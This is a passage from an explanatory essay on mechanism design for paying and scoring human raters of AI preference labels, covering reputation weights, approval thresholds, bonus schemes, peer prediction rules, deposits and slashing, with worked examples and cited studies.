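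Even with customers' verdicts as the outcome, the rule rewards raters for predicting those verdicts rather than for reporting their own preferences. In the model, a rater's preference and their forecast of the outcome are the same number. In practice, a rater may prefer the second response and know that most customers will choose the first. This rater keeps the most weight by predicting the customers' choice, so the platform ends up with a panel of good forecasters. A company may want such a panel, but its ratings aren't a sample of what people prefer.

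The model also treats weight as the rater's goal. A rater who seeks influence wants weight in order to use it, and may at some point give up some of it to shift the average on a topic they care about. The proof of honesty doesn't cover this case, because raters in the model gain nothing from the direction in which the average moves.

All weights fall over time, so a rater with an error of 0.10 is down to about 0.55 after 50 rounds. If newcomers started at 1, they would have nearly twice that rater's influence, and everyone would have a reason to open a new account. The 2026 paper considers newcomers who start with less weight than established raters, and gives an upper limit on how long a more accurate newcomer takes to overtake an established rater. At a step size of 0.12, a newcomer who starts with half the established rater's weight and has an error 0.15 lower takes at most 39 rounds.

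### Raters who care about their share

Raters in Hao and Duan's model value their raw weight, but their influence depends on their share of the total. If the platform doubled everyone's weight, nobody would have more influence. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) make this point about forecasters in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*. They show that under multiplicative weights, forecasters who care about their share can gain by misreporting, even when they are scored by squared error.

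In the counterexample, one forecaster believes an event is 50% likely while all the others say it is impossible. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so each unit of the first forecaster's weight becomes a larger share of the total. Accuracy is therefore worth more to the first forecaster if the event happens, which is a reason to report more than 50%. But the gain can be tiny. With five raters and a step size of 0.12, the best report is about 52%, and it raises the expected share by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A rater would hardly bother to misreport for so little, though the example covers only one round with equal starting weights.

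Freeman and colleagues repair the rule by measuring each forecaster's loss against the weighted average loss of the group. Write π for a forecaster's share:

$$\pi_i^{t+1} = \pi_i^t\left(1 - \alpha\left(\ell_i^t - \sum_j \pi_j^t \ell_j^t\right)\right)$$

Because the shares always add up to 1, the platform doesn't need the rescaling that made lying worthwhile. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) states the general principle that if a forecaster's next share is a linear function of their own loss, they maximize that share by minimizing their expected loss. With a proper loss, they do this by reporting what they believe.

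The repaired rule comes from the theory of betting. Each forecaster wagers a fraction α of their current share on their next forecast, and those who beat the group's average win share from those who don't. This is a form of reputation staking in which the stake is the points themselves. The platform loses almost no accuracy by using it. Freeman and colleagues prove that regret is at most 2√(T ln N), about the same as Hao and Duan's bound. The accurate rater among four who always answer "50–50" would end with about 63% of the total.

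They also tested the rule on real forecasts from FiveThirtyEight's American football contest. About 15,700 people took part in the 2018–19 season, and 302 of them forecast all 267 games. On groups drawn from these 302, the repaired rule performed almost identically to ordinary multiplicative weights. Hedge, a standard rule that cuts weights exponentially and offers no guarantee of honesty, did better than both. All the rules received the same forecasts, so the test shows that the repair barely affects performance, but not that it makes anyone more honest. The forecasts could also be checked against final scores, and human feedback often has no such outcome to check against.

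Freeman and colleagues' guarantee covers only forecasters who look one round ahead. Those who plan further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, although the gains in the paper's examples are negligible. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first rule that keeps forecasters who plan further ahead honest and still has vanishing regret. For every past round, the platform picks one forecaster at random and gives them a penalty point with a probability that rises with their loss in that round. It then follows the forecaster with the fewest points, instead of using weights. The proof requires forecasters to treat the rounds as independent. The regret grows with √N instead of √ln N, where N is the number of forecasters, a difference of nearly a factor of five when N is 100.

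All these rules need several raters to judge the same pair, but a buyer of preference labels may pay for only one label per pair. When the platform receives only one forecaster's report per round, Freeman and colleagues' regret bound grows as T^(2/3), and Komiyama and colleagues believe that no truthful rule can improve on this. Hao and Duan (2026) claim a bound that grows as the square root of T in this setting. The results may not conflict, because Komiyama and colleagues model forecasters who want to be selected, whereas Hao and Duan model raters who want to accumulate weight.

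### Who gets to see the task

Most platforms use reputation more bluntly, to decide who may work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a requester can approve or reject each submission. A rejected worker isn't paid for that submission, and their approval rate falls. Other requesters can hide tasks from workers whose rate is below a minimum, commonly 95%.

More than a decade ago, researchers compared 458 Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates above 95% and 236 with lower rates. All of them took a personality survey, and most also got attention checks, one of which asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. Only 2.6% of the workers above the threshold failed at least one check, compared with 33.9% of those below it. High-rated workers also answered related questions more consistently, and adding attention checks did not improve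 their answers. The study used real people and found a large difference, but the task was a survey. The experiment also leaves unclear whether high-rated workers took care because they feared losing access or because they were already careful people.

When the researchers tried to repeat the comparison, they recruited 537 workers with approval rates above 95% in less than two days. They found only about 30 with rates below 90% in ten days, even after raising the payment from 70 cents to a dollar. Careless workers may have left the platform, but requesters may also have been approving nearly everything, in which case a 95% threshold excluded hardly anyone.

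Requesters have little reason to reject bad work. Rejecting it saves them a few cents, risks an argument with the worker, and mostly protects other requesters. If enough requesters approve everything, scores bunch together at the top and do little to distinguish good workers from careless ones. The paper on *Boomerang*, a reputation system, cites 2015 work by Horton and Golden on "reputation inflation" in an online labor market. Boomerang is meant to change requesters' incentives by making the consequences of their feedback rebound on them. A platform could apply the idea by offering a requester's next batch first to the workers that requester had rated highly, so a requester who gave everyone top marks would get the careless workers back.

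This would help less with preference labels, because it depends on buyers knowing which raters they want to hire again. A buyer who can't tell good labels from guesses will probably approve both. A buyer who rejects any label that differs from an expert's will push honest raters below the threshold, since they would disagree with the expert on at least a third of the pairs.

An approval rate is a running average, so each rejection hurts newcomers most. A worker with ten approvals falls to 91% after one rejection and needs nine more approvals to get back to the 95% cutoff, while a worker with 1,000 approvals can take 52 rejections in a row and stay above it.

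### Threshold bonuses and linear bonuses

A platform can also tie pay to a rater's results on the checks without changing the rater's influence or access. Liu and colleagues compare two common schemes. A threshold bonus pays a fixed sum to everyone who passes enough checks. A linear bonus pays in proportion to the share of checks passed.

Suppose a rater labels 100 pairs twice, and a fully attentive rater would match their first answer 90% of the time. One platform pays $50 for at least 85 matches, and another pays 50 cents for every match.

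| Attention | Expected matches | Chance of reaching 85 | Average threshold bonus | Average linear bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 96% | $48 | $45 |
| 80% | 82 | 26% | $13 | $41 |
| 60% | 74 | under 1% | under $1 | $37 |

The threshold bonus strongly motivates raters near the cutoff but gives those far below it almost no reason to improve. A rater who goes from 50% attention to 60% earns almost nothing extra. The linear bonus pays the same for each equal increase in attention, but at 50 cents a match, going from 80% to 100% earns a rater only $4 more.

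Liu and colleagues ask how close each scheme can come to an ideal in which the company sees exactly how attentive the rater is and pays accordingly. In their model, the rater chooses a level of attention by weighing expected pay against effort. The rater is also risk-averse, willing to accept somewhat less money on average to avoid uncertainty. The company benefits from better labels but has to compensate the rater for the luck involved in the checks, and this compensation is the difference between a real contract and the ideal one.

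They prove that with n checks, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the best linear bonus and 1/√(n log n) under the best threshold bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the gap to 25% of its size under the linear bonus and to about 44% under the threshold bonus. No contract can shrink the gap faster than 1/n.

The threshold bonus does worse because raters aim only slightly above the cutoff. Aiming higher would take more effort and barely change their chance of a bonus. The margin narrows as the number of checks grows. A rater who does exactly what the company wanted can therefore still miss the whole bonus through bad luck. Under a linear bonus, bad luck reduces the bonus only by the pay for a few matches.

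A more informative check helps both schemes. For a rater at 80% attention, a repeated pair with 90% consistency carries about 15 times as much information as a review by an expert who agrees with attentive raters 63% of the time. The company would therefore need about 15 times as many expert reviews to get equally close to the ideal. This comparison holds only for inattentive raters who guess, not for those who follow a shortcut.

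The advantage of linear bonuses depends on how the model treats risk and effort. If raters don't mind risk, a linear bonus reaches the ideal with any number of checks. If raters can choose only among a few levels of effort, such as "read everything" and "guess", threshold bonuses approach the best outcome available under that restriction exponentially fast, as Frick and colleagues showed earlier. Liu and colleagues consider continuous effort more realistic. Their numerical examples use assumed formulas for effort and the value of money, and they didn't pay any raters under either scheme. Their theorems cover only how fast the gap shrinks, so a threshold bonus could still be better when checks are few.

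A linear bonus may also have to be very steep. In the example, suppose a rater values the effort of giving the last fifth of their attention at $20. The platform would have to pay $2.50 per match to make that effort worthwhile, which comes to $225 for a fully attentive rater. To bring that rater's average pay back down to $45, it would have to subtract $180 from everybody, and a rater with fewer than 72 matches would owe the platform money. Liu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the range of possible wages is wide enough. To use such a contract with an anonymous crowd, a platform would have to collect the money before the work began.

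## Paying raters for agreement with their peers

The bonuses described so far depend on gold questions, experts or repeated pairs. A platform can also pay raters according to how their labels relate to other people's, which requires no answer key. The simplest version pays a fixed sum whenever two raters match, but this gives them a reason to guess what others will say. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that use only the raters' reports and are meant to remove that incentive. Under the right assumptions, honesty is each rater's best choice as long as everyone else is honest.

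### Why paying for a match backfires

In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a game, later known as the ESP Game, that showed two players the same image and gave them points for typing the same label. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding reports that nobody can verify, and explains that players in this one can score better by giving a less specific label than they could. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by typing "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

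Preference labels have the same problem. Suppose a platform pays $1 per match, and a rater prefers the second response but expects 70% of the others to pick the first. The rater would earn an average of 30 cents by reporting honestly and 70 cents by misreporting.

Raters earn even more if they all pick the longer response without reading either one. They then match every time and earn the full dollar, whereas honest raters match only 58% of the time on a pair that splits them 70/30.

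The ESP Game was very successful anyway, and Waggoner and Chen set out to explain why in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*. One likely reason is that most pictures have an obvious subject and the players had little else to coordinate on. Raters who compare two essays, however, can coordinate on length, formatting or tone.

### Early peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the first fix in 2005. Raters report only their own answer. The platform turns each answer into a forecast of what another rater will say, and pays the rater according to how accurate the forecast is.

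Suppose the first response always comes from a popular assistant, and 90% of people prefer it on half the pairs and 60% on the other half. A rater who prefers the first response should expect a peer to pick it 78% of the time, and a rater who prefers the second should still expect a peer to pick the first 66% of the time. Paying for matches would therefore make a rater who prefers the second response lie. Instead, the platform records a forecast that a peer will pick the first response, set at 78% for anyone who answers "first" and 66% for anyone who answers "second", and pays a dollar minus the forecast's squared error. The rater who prefers the second response now expects 77.6 cents from saying so and 76.1 cents from lying.

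The platform has to know all these percentages in advance, and the advantage of honesty is only 1.5 cents. If all raters answer "first" without reading, each earns 95 cents. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, write that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium under such rules. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no rater can gain by changing only their own.

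Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) doesn't require the platform to know the percentages. Each rater answers and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than raters predicted, so one given by 30% of raters can earn well if they predicted 20%. The drawback is that raters must answer a second, harder question about every pair.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) ask raters only for their choices, but on several tasks. In the simplest case, a rater gains a point for matching a peer on a task they share and loses one if the same answer matches the peer's answer to a *different* task. Two people who always answer "first" gain and lose a point every time, so they earn nothing. The rule treats tasks as interchangeable and unrelated, but comparisons often aren't. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C.

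### The bonus-penalty rule

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, make use of this connection between comparisons. Their rule needs three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, and three raters who each label one pair:

- The rater whose pay the platform is calculating compares A with B.
- The *bonus peer* compares C with B.
- The *penalty peer* compares C with A.

Each report s is +1 if the person prefers the first response named in their pair and −1 if they prefer the second. Write i for the rater, j for the bonus peer and k for the penalty peer. The rater's payment in points is

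$$U = s_i s_j - s_i s_k$$

A rater who prefers A to B has learned something about both responses. B is probably weak, so C is likely to beat it, and A is probably strong, so C is likely to lose to it. The rater should therefore expect to match the bonus peer more often than the penalty peer. If the rater reports that A is better, there are four possible results:

| Bonus peer prefers | Penalty peer prefers | Combined order | Rater's points |
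|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | A to C | A, C, B | +2 |
| C to B | C to A | C, A, B | 0 |
| B to C | A to C | A, B, C | 0 |
| B to C | C to A | none, the labels form a circle | −2 |

Suppose an honest rater matches the bonus peer 70% of the time and the penalty peer 40% of the time. The first term averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the second averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the rater earns an average of 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6 points per comparison. A rater who always reports the opposite of their preference averages −0.6, because matches become mismatches and mismatches become matches. A rater who flips a coin matches each peer half the time and averages 0.

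Under the coin-flipping model, a rater who attends to a share η of the pairs earns 0.6η, so pay is proportional to attention. Pay also depends on the peers' attention, and a fully attentive rater earns only 0.3 if both peers guess on half their pairs.

### What the theorem promises

Chen, Feng and Yu assume *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority preferring A to C is larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this. If 60% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model implies that about 78% prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu also assume that raters draw their preferences from the same population, and that nobody has a reason to favor one response before reading.

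They prove that honesty is then a strict equilibrium, which means that a rater who deviates while everyone else is honest earns less on average. No equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy earns raters more than honesty, and the only other one that earns as much is for everyone to report the opposite of what they think. If all raters use a strategy that ignores their preferences, such as guessing or always giving the same answer, they average zero points. The theorem requires at least three raters and three responses, and each pair of responses must be linked by a third.

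The platform doesn't need to know how popular each response is. Three raters can label the three pairs once each, whereas many of the reputation rules above need several raters on the same pair. Datasets such as HH-RLHF have only two responses per prompt, though, so a platform would have to generate a third and pay for the extra comparisons. Chen and colleagues calculate that adapting an arbitrary set of comparisons takes at most six times as many comparisons.

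They also prove that no essentially different payment works in every case where the rater is more likely to match one peer than the other. A platform can still multiply the points by a constant, or add an amount that doesn't depend on the rater's own report. For example, it could add two points to every payment so that nobody loses money. In the example above, the honest rater would then get 2.6 points and the guesser 2.0.

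### Tests on sushi and music

To test the rule, Chen and colleagues computed what people in existing datasets would have earned, treating their recorded preferences as honest reports. In one dataset, Japanese respondents had ranked ten types of sushi. The main test used 249 women of similar age and background, chosen to avoid large violations of transitivity, and averaged each woman's payment over 100 randomly drawn triples. A second test used all 5,000 respondents.

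The other dataset came from Last.fm, a music site, and recorded which artists each of 1,892 users listened to. It contained no comparisons, so a friend served as the bonus peer and a non-friend as the penalty peer, on the theory that friends have similar tastes.

| Data | Average points | People with positive points |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi, 249 selected women | 0.137 | 76.3% |
| Sushi, all 5,000 respondents | 0.138 | 78.5% |
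| Last.fm, Lady Gaga | 0.37 | 76% |
| Last.fm, The Beatles | 0.137 | 68.5% |

When Chen and colleagues replaced everyone's answers with random ones, only about half the people in the main sushi test and the Lady Gaga test had positive points. The gap between recorded and random answers was much less clear in the Beatles test. These simulations used real preferences, but nobody chose an answer with the payment in mind. They therefore test the assumptions about how preferences relate, but not whether the incentive changes behavior.

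The sushi averages are also far below the 0.6 in the worked example. An average of 0.138 means that about 20% of the triples formed a circle, compared with 25% for coin flips. After 100 payments each, more than a fifth of the respondents would still have earned no more than someone answering by coin flip could expect, some because they had unusual tastes and others because of bad luck.

### What the theorem leaves open

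If everyone reports the less preferred response, the signs cancel and the payments are the same as if everyone were honest. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that this can't be avoided for a large class of payment rules when the platform doesn't know in advance how opinions are distributed. This is probably a minor problem in practice, because raters would have little reason to agree on this strategy and a few obvious gold questions would expose it.

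The theorem also doesn't rule out equilibria in which different raters follow different strategies and earn more than they would by being honest. Chen and colleagues think these would take too much coordination to arise naturally, but organized groups of raters could coordinate on purpose.

A more serious problem is that raters can see more than the model assumes. If everyone picks the longer response, their labels never form a circle. In each triple, the rater who compared the longest response with the shortest earns two points and the other two earn nothing, for an average of 0.67. No crowd can average more, because three raters earn two points in total when their labels are consistent and lose six when the labels form a circle. Raters who only look at length would therefore earn more than the honest rater in the worked example, and nearly five times as much as the average sushi respondent.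 None of them could gain by going back to honest labels while the others kept judging by length.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that raters can base their reports only on their preferences. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes the same limitation in earlier peer prediction models, where raters may earn more by agreeing to report some unintended signal than by reporting honestly.

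In the theorem, raters know their preference without effort, but real raters have to read two responses to find out. Suppose a rater values the two minutes this takes at 50 cents. With an honest average of 0.6 points, the platform must pay at least 83 cents a point to make reading worthwhile. With the sushi average, it must pay about $3.60 a point. At that rate, if the platform also adds two points to every payment so that nobody loses money, a guesser would earn more than $7 per comparison. Chen and colleagues say that the rule could be extended to a choice between working and not working, but more levels of effort would require further assumptions.

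The model also assumes that raters care only about their own payment, so it leaves out influence-seeking and adversarial raters. It further assumes that raters have similar tastes. When they don't, a rater whose peers mostly hold the opposite view may gain by misreporting.

### Paying for agreement on a ranking

A more recent rule returns to paying for agreement but asks for more than one comparison. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, have each rater rank several responses. For every pair of responses, a rater gains a point if a peer puts them in the same order and loses one if the peer reverses them. If two raters rank M responses and disagree about the order of d pairs, each earns

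$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2} - 2d$$

With four responses there are six pairs, so two raters who disagree about one pair earn four points each.

This rule assumes that responses have an underlying order of quality, and that each rater's impression of which of two responses is better is more likely to be right than wrong. A rater who prefers A to B should then expect a peer to agree, because the rater's own impression is evidence about which response is better. The rule therefore rewards honest answers, but the assumption excludes the rater who prefers B and knows that most people prefer A. With only two responses, the rule is the same as paying for a match, and its guarantee depends entirely on this assumption. The assumption is more plausible for the quality of an explanation than for its tone.

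In return, Chen and colleagues prove a stronger result. If a rater's peers are honest, reporting honestly gives the rater at least as good a chance of reaching any target score as reporting anything else. The guarantee therefore covers raters who dislike risk and those who only need a minimum score to be hired again. It also holds when some raters are more accurate than others, whereas the bonus-penalty rule assumes all raters draw from the same distribution.

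Everyone could still submit the same fixed ranking and earn the maximum payment. Chen and colleagues propose shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each rater, so that raters have no common labels to coordinate on. They prove that, if raters can't rely on a response's position or label, they earn the maximum only if they all rank honestly or all reverse their honest rankings. Raters could still rank by length, unless the rephrasing changed which response was longest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge such shared cues as a limitation, giving the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions.

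In simulations with 25 artificial raters and 30 items, honest reports were more likely than random ones to reach any given level of payment. With the sushi rankings, this didn't hold at every level, though honest reports still did better overall. Chen and colleagues also measured how sharply pay falls as a rater becomes less accurate, relative to how much pay varies by chance. In their synthetic tests, the ranking rule did better on this measure than the alternatives, including a version of the bonus-penalty rule, as the number of items grew. They didn't test either rule on people who knew how their pay was calculated.

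In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) address the missing question of effort by modelling both how hard raters work and whether they report honestly. Their model uses the same assumptions developers make when training reward models. They propose a payment framework called *Acyclic Peer Agreement* and define three properties it should have, concerning uninformed answers, honest reporting and effort. They write that they "hope to prove" it can satisfy all three, so these properties are not yet guaranteed.

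### Whether people find the honest equilibrium

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on this question. They recruited over 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk. In the game's Halloween story, each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy from a house whose type they didn't know, then told a clown which kind they had. The clown paid each player according to what the whole group claimed. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds, saw a summary of earlier claims, and couldn't talk to each other.

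The payments followed a peer prediction rule by Jurca and Faltings that includes the 2005 rule as a special case. In one of the paper's examples, a player averages $0.91 if everyone is honest, $1.50 if everyone always claims one kind of candy, and $1.20 if everyone always claims the other. Most players coordinated like this when it paid more than honesty.

With four players, Gao and colleagues could change the payments so that everyone making the same claim was unstable or paid less than honesty. In one example, honesty pays about $0.50 and identical claims pay $0.15. These payments kept players from settling on identical claims but didn't make them honest. When people played alone, without peer prediction, most consistently told the truth.

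Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic reporting. Their players knew their candy without effort, whereas a rater has to read. The effort of reading gives a platform more reason to offer an incentive, but also makes an uninformative strategy more attractive. The experiment also kept the same group together throughout and told players that misreporting was perfectly acceptable. A platform that asks for honest opinions and gives a rater different peers for every pair should make coordination harder, though raters can still talk on forums.

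Other experiments are more encouraging. In 2012, John and colleagues asked psychologists about questionable research practices, and more admitted to them under the Bayesian truth serum than in a control group. Lehmann describes a 2021 trial by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people from Prolific. Participants who could earn more by predicting a highly skilled team's forecasts were more accurate than those without an accuracy incentive. The team was separate from the participants and acted somewhat like an expert reviewer, so the trial doesn't show what happens when ordinary raters judge one another. Garcin and Faltings (2014) found in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets on an experimental opinion-poll platform.

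Lehmann finds the evidence from experiments with people limited and generally weak, and doesn't yet recommend using these schemes in science, policy or business. The main reason is that the schemes are complex, and an incentive can't work as intended if people don't understand how their answers affect their pay. The bonus-penalty rule is short, but a rater would have to trust that two strangers' labels on two other pairs make honesty worthwhile. None of these experiments asked people to compare AI responses.

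### From payments to a reputation score

A platform could use these payments to update a reputation score instead of paying them out. The bonus-penalty points run from −2 to +2, so adding two and dividing by four turns them into a check result between 0 and 1. In the worked example, the moving average from the previous section would settle around 0.65 for the honest rater, 0.50 for the guesser and 0.35 for the liar. Unlike Hao and Duan's weights, this score doesn't require the platform to learn later which response was right.

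The score would be very noisy, though. If honest raters average 0.138 points, as in the sushi data, distinguishing full attention from 80% attention takes about 26,000 comparisons, more than the 3,800 for expert review. Using several pairs of peers to score each label would reduce this number. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated peer prediction on three million peer grades from the edX course platform. They examined both the incentive to work and how much scores varied, because variable scores affect fairness and make it harder for participants to learn from their results.

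A reputation score can strengthen the incentive without raising cash payments. Suppose the platform pays one cent per point, and each point also raises a rater's expected future earnings by four cents through better tasks. The gain from honesty over guessing is then 3 cents per comparison instead of 0.6. Raters who plan to leave next week would gain only 0.6 cents. And if access depends on a minimum score, a rater safely above it gains little from reading the next pair.

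Raters who care about their *rank* might also want to lower other people's scores, a motive the bonus-penalty theorem doesn't cover. In a simple case, lying lowers the liar's own score more than it lowers anyone else's. If three raters in a triple would each average 0.6 points by being honest and one of them lies, the liar's average falls to −0.6 and the other two raters' averages fall to 0.

Status can also make a bad equilibrium harder to leave. Suppose established raters all pick the longer response without reading, while an honest newcomer reads both responses and prefers the longer one 60% of the time. The established raters average 0.67 points and the newcomer about 0.13. Under a cash scheme, the newcomer loses some pay. If points also decide who gets more work, the newcomer loses access to tasks, and the platform loses its only honest rater.

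## Deposits that raters can lose

A platform that collects a deposit before the work begins can fine anonymous raters who would otherwise leave without paying. The deposit must be larger when guessing saves more effort, or when guessers fail the checks only slightly more often than careful raters do. Checks on preference labels are so noisy that if the deposit is large enough to stop guessing, careful raters who are wrongly failed can lose more than the job pays.

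### How large the stake has to be

Guessing stops paying once the extra penalties it brings cost at least as much as the effort it saves. Suppose a platform audits a share a of tasks. Each failed audit costs the rater a stake S, plus future earnings worth V because their reputation score falls. Careful raters fail a share f_h of their audits and guessers fail a share f_c. If guessing saves effort worth g per task, the platform needs

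$$g \le a\,(f_c - f_h)\,(S + V)$$

The incentive to read carefully depends on how much more often guessers lose their deposits than careful raters do. If both groups lose them equally often, the penalty gives raters no reason to read.

Suppose a task pays $0.50 and doing it carefully takes effort that the rater values at $0.30. The platform audits 10% of tasks, and guessers fail half their audits while careful raters fail a quarter. Guessing raises the chance of a penalty by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.25), or 2.5 percentage points per task. If reputation is worth nothing, the stake must be $0.30 / 0.025 = $12 for the expected loss from guessing to match the effort it saves.

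A careful rater fails an audit on 2.5% of tasks and so loses an average of $0.30 per task, while the guesser loses $0.60. Once the careful rater's cost of care is included, both end up $0.10 per task worse off than if they hadn't worked, so the stake removes the incentive to guess but leaves raters no reason to take the job.

The table changes one thing at a time and recalculates the smallest stake that deters guessing.

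| Change | Stake | Careful rater's average loss of deposit per task | Left per task after effort and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.00 | $0.30 | −$0.10 |
| Pay rises to $0.80 | $12.00 | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| Platform audits every task | $1.20 | $0.30 | −$0.10 |
| Careful raters fail only 5% of audits | $6.67 | $0.03 | $0.17 |
| Careful raters fail 37% of audits | $23.08 | $0.85 | −$0.65 |
| A failed audit also costs $8 in future earnings | $4.00 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

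Higher pay keeps careful raters in the job but does not change the required stake, because guessers receive the higher pay too. If the platform withholds payment for tasks that fail an audit, the lost payment acts as a small extra stake, so the deposit in the original example can be 50 cents smaller. The job is still risky at 80 cents per task, since about 11% of careful raters would finish 100 tasks with net earnings below the value of their effort.

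More audits mean a smaller stake, but they don't help the careful rater. When V is zero and the stake is just large enough, the careful rater's average loss per task is

$$g\,\frac{f_h}{f_c - f_h}$$

The audit rate cancels out of the formula because, with ten times as many audits, the careful rater pays a fine one tenth the size ten times as often.

More accurate checks help. A 5% failure rate is realistic for gold questions with obvious answers, as long as raters can't spot those questions and guess on the rest. Careful raters would fail 37% of checks by an expert who agreed with them as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with Anthropic's raters. At that rate, the platform would have to pay about $1.15 per task for a careful rater to break even.

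Reputation can replace part of the deposit. In the last row, the careful rater loses an average of 10 cents of deposit and 20 cents of future income per task. The total is still 30 cents, but the rater needs less cash to start. However, a good score is worth $8 only if the platform or its customers will pay high scorers that much more.

All these figures are for a rater who guesses to save effort. If an outsider pays a rater $5 for each label that favors its product, and those labels fail audits as often as guesses do, the gain rises to $5.30 and the stake to $212.

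### One verdict on many audits

In the example, the platform takes $12 for each failed audit. A single deposit for a whole batch can work much worse or much better, depending on when the rater loses it.

Suppose a platform takes one $12 deposit for 100 tasks and keeps it after the first failed audit. A rater who guesses will lose the deposit 99% of the time, and a careful rater 92% of the time. Guessing adds less than a dollar to the expected penalty and saves the rater $30 worth of effort.

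Counting a rater's failures before deciding whether to slash the deposit works much better. Suppose the platform audits 40 tasks in a batch of 400 and slashes the deposit only if the rater fails at least 16. A careful rater would lose the deposit 2.6% of the time and a guesser 92% of the time. A $134 deposit is enough to deter guessing on the entire batch, and it costs a careful rater less than one cent per task on average, down from 30 cents.

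This deposit doesn't deter partial guessing. A rater who guesses on one task in five saves $24 and adds only about $12 to their expected penalty. Deterring that rater would take a deposit of about $270, more than the $200 the batch pays. The average cost to a careful rater would still be under two cents per task, but roughly one careful rater in 38 would lose the full $270 on each batch. Many people who label data for 50 cents a task don't have $270 to deposit.

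### Stakes and reputation in a simulation

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, derive a similar condition for computer operators who run training jobs. AME is a proposed system for dividing the revenue from AI-generated images among the people who contributed data, models and prompts. The system hires the operators, who could save money by skipping some of the computation. Each operator locks up a stake before a job, and the system spot-checks the results.

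Write R for the payment, δη for the share of it that cheating saves, p for the audit rate, γ for the share of the stake that the system slashes, and βΔV for the present value of the earnings an operator loses when their reputation falls. The stake must satisfy

$$p\,(R + \gamma S + \beta\,\Delta V) > \delta\eta R$$

R is inside the brackets because an operator who fails an audit also loses the payment. If cheating saves 48% of the payment, the system audits 10% of jobs, and reputation is worth nothing, the stake must be at least 3.8 times the payment. Costs vary between operators, so Shi and colleagues recommend a stake of seven times the payment. They put the practical minimum for audits at 5% of jobs. Below that, even a stake of 15 times the payment satisfied the condition in less than 99% of their simulated cases.

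In their model, an audit always catches a cheat and never fails an honest operator. With audits that accurate, the 50-cent rating task would need a stake of only $2.50, and careful raters would never lose it. With the failure rates in the earlier example, and payment withheld in the same way, the stake is $11.50. If guessers passed half their audits but careful raters never failed, the stake would be $5.50, so the rest of the increase comes from careful raters failing audits. Both kinds of error are rare when an auditor can rerun a calculation.

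Shi and colleagues also say that, even with a small stake, operators have no incentive to cheat once the lost future earnings reach a share δη of one payment. But under their own formula, if cheating saves 48% and the audit rate is 10%, the lost future earnings would have to be worth 3.8 payments, about eight times as much as they say.

To see how the incentives affect behavior over time, they simulated 100 agents over 500 rounds. Each agent chose to be honest or to cheat, and learned from its gains and losses which choice left it better off.

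| Rules | Share of jobs audited | Honesty in the final rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No stakes or checks | None | 1.2% |
| Stakes only | 10% | 89.1% |
| Stakes and reputation | 10% | 95.7% |
| Stakes only, full audits | 100% | 98.8% |

Adding reputation had about the same effect as raising the audit rate from 10% to 14%, without the cost of the extra audits. Full audits cost ten times as much as the 10% rate and probably produced as much honesty as the simulation allowed. In the last round, the agents still made about 2.4% of their choices at random. If half of those choices were to cheat, they would account for the entire remaining cheating rate of 1.2%.

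With few audits, an agent can cheat many times before it is caught, and may learn in the meantime that cheating is worthwhile. People could learn the same thing, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the incentives only in simulation. The simulated agents didn't have to read anything, decide between two good answers, or worry about losing a deposit through bad luck. The results support adding reputation to stakes when checks are reliable, but support it less when they aren't.

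### Fines that depend on reputation

In AME, reputation affects future revenue. A platform can also use it to set the odds of a fine. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, propose this for auditing the step-by-step reasoning that AI models produce. Their system divides the reasoning into segments, and programs, language models or people vote on whether each segment is sound. Each human auditor has a reputation score r between 0 and 1, which is a moving average of their correct votes. A correct vote earns a reward. An incorrect vote leads to a fine with probability

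$$p_{\text{slash}}(r) = p_{\min} + (p_{\max} - p_{\min})(1 - r)$$

An auditor with a perfect record faces the lowest chance of a fine, on the reasonable assumption that their mistakes are more likely to be honest. In this form of reputation staking, the terms of an auditor's deposit depend on their reputation score.

In the paper's example, the reward is 6, the fine is 8, and the slashing probability runs from 0.2 to 0.5. Even at the highest slashing probability, an honest auditor who is wrong on 30% of votes earns 3.0 per vote on average, while a saboteur who is always wrong loses 4.0. Huang and colleagues put the chance that the honest auditor fails to make a profit over a day's 1,440 votes below one in 10^80. That figure is believable only if the auditor's errors are close to independent, which they aren't when an auditor misunderstands the instructions and makes the same mistake all day.

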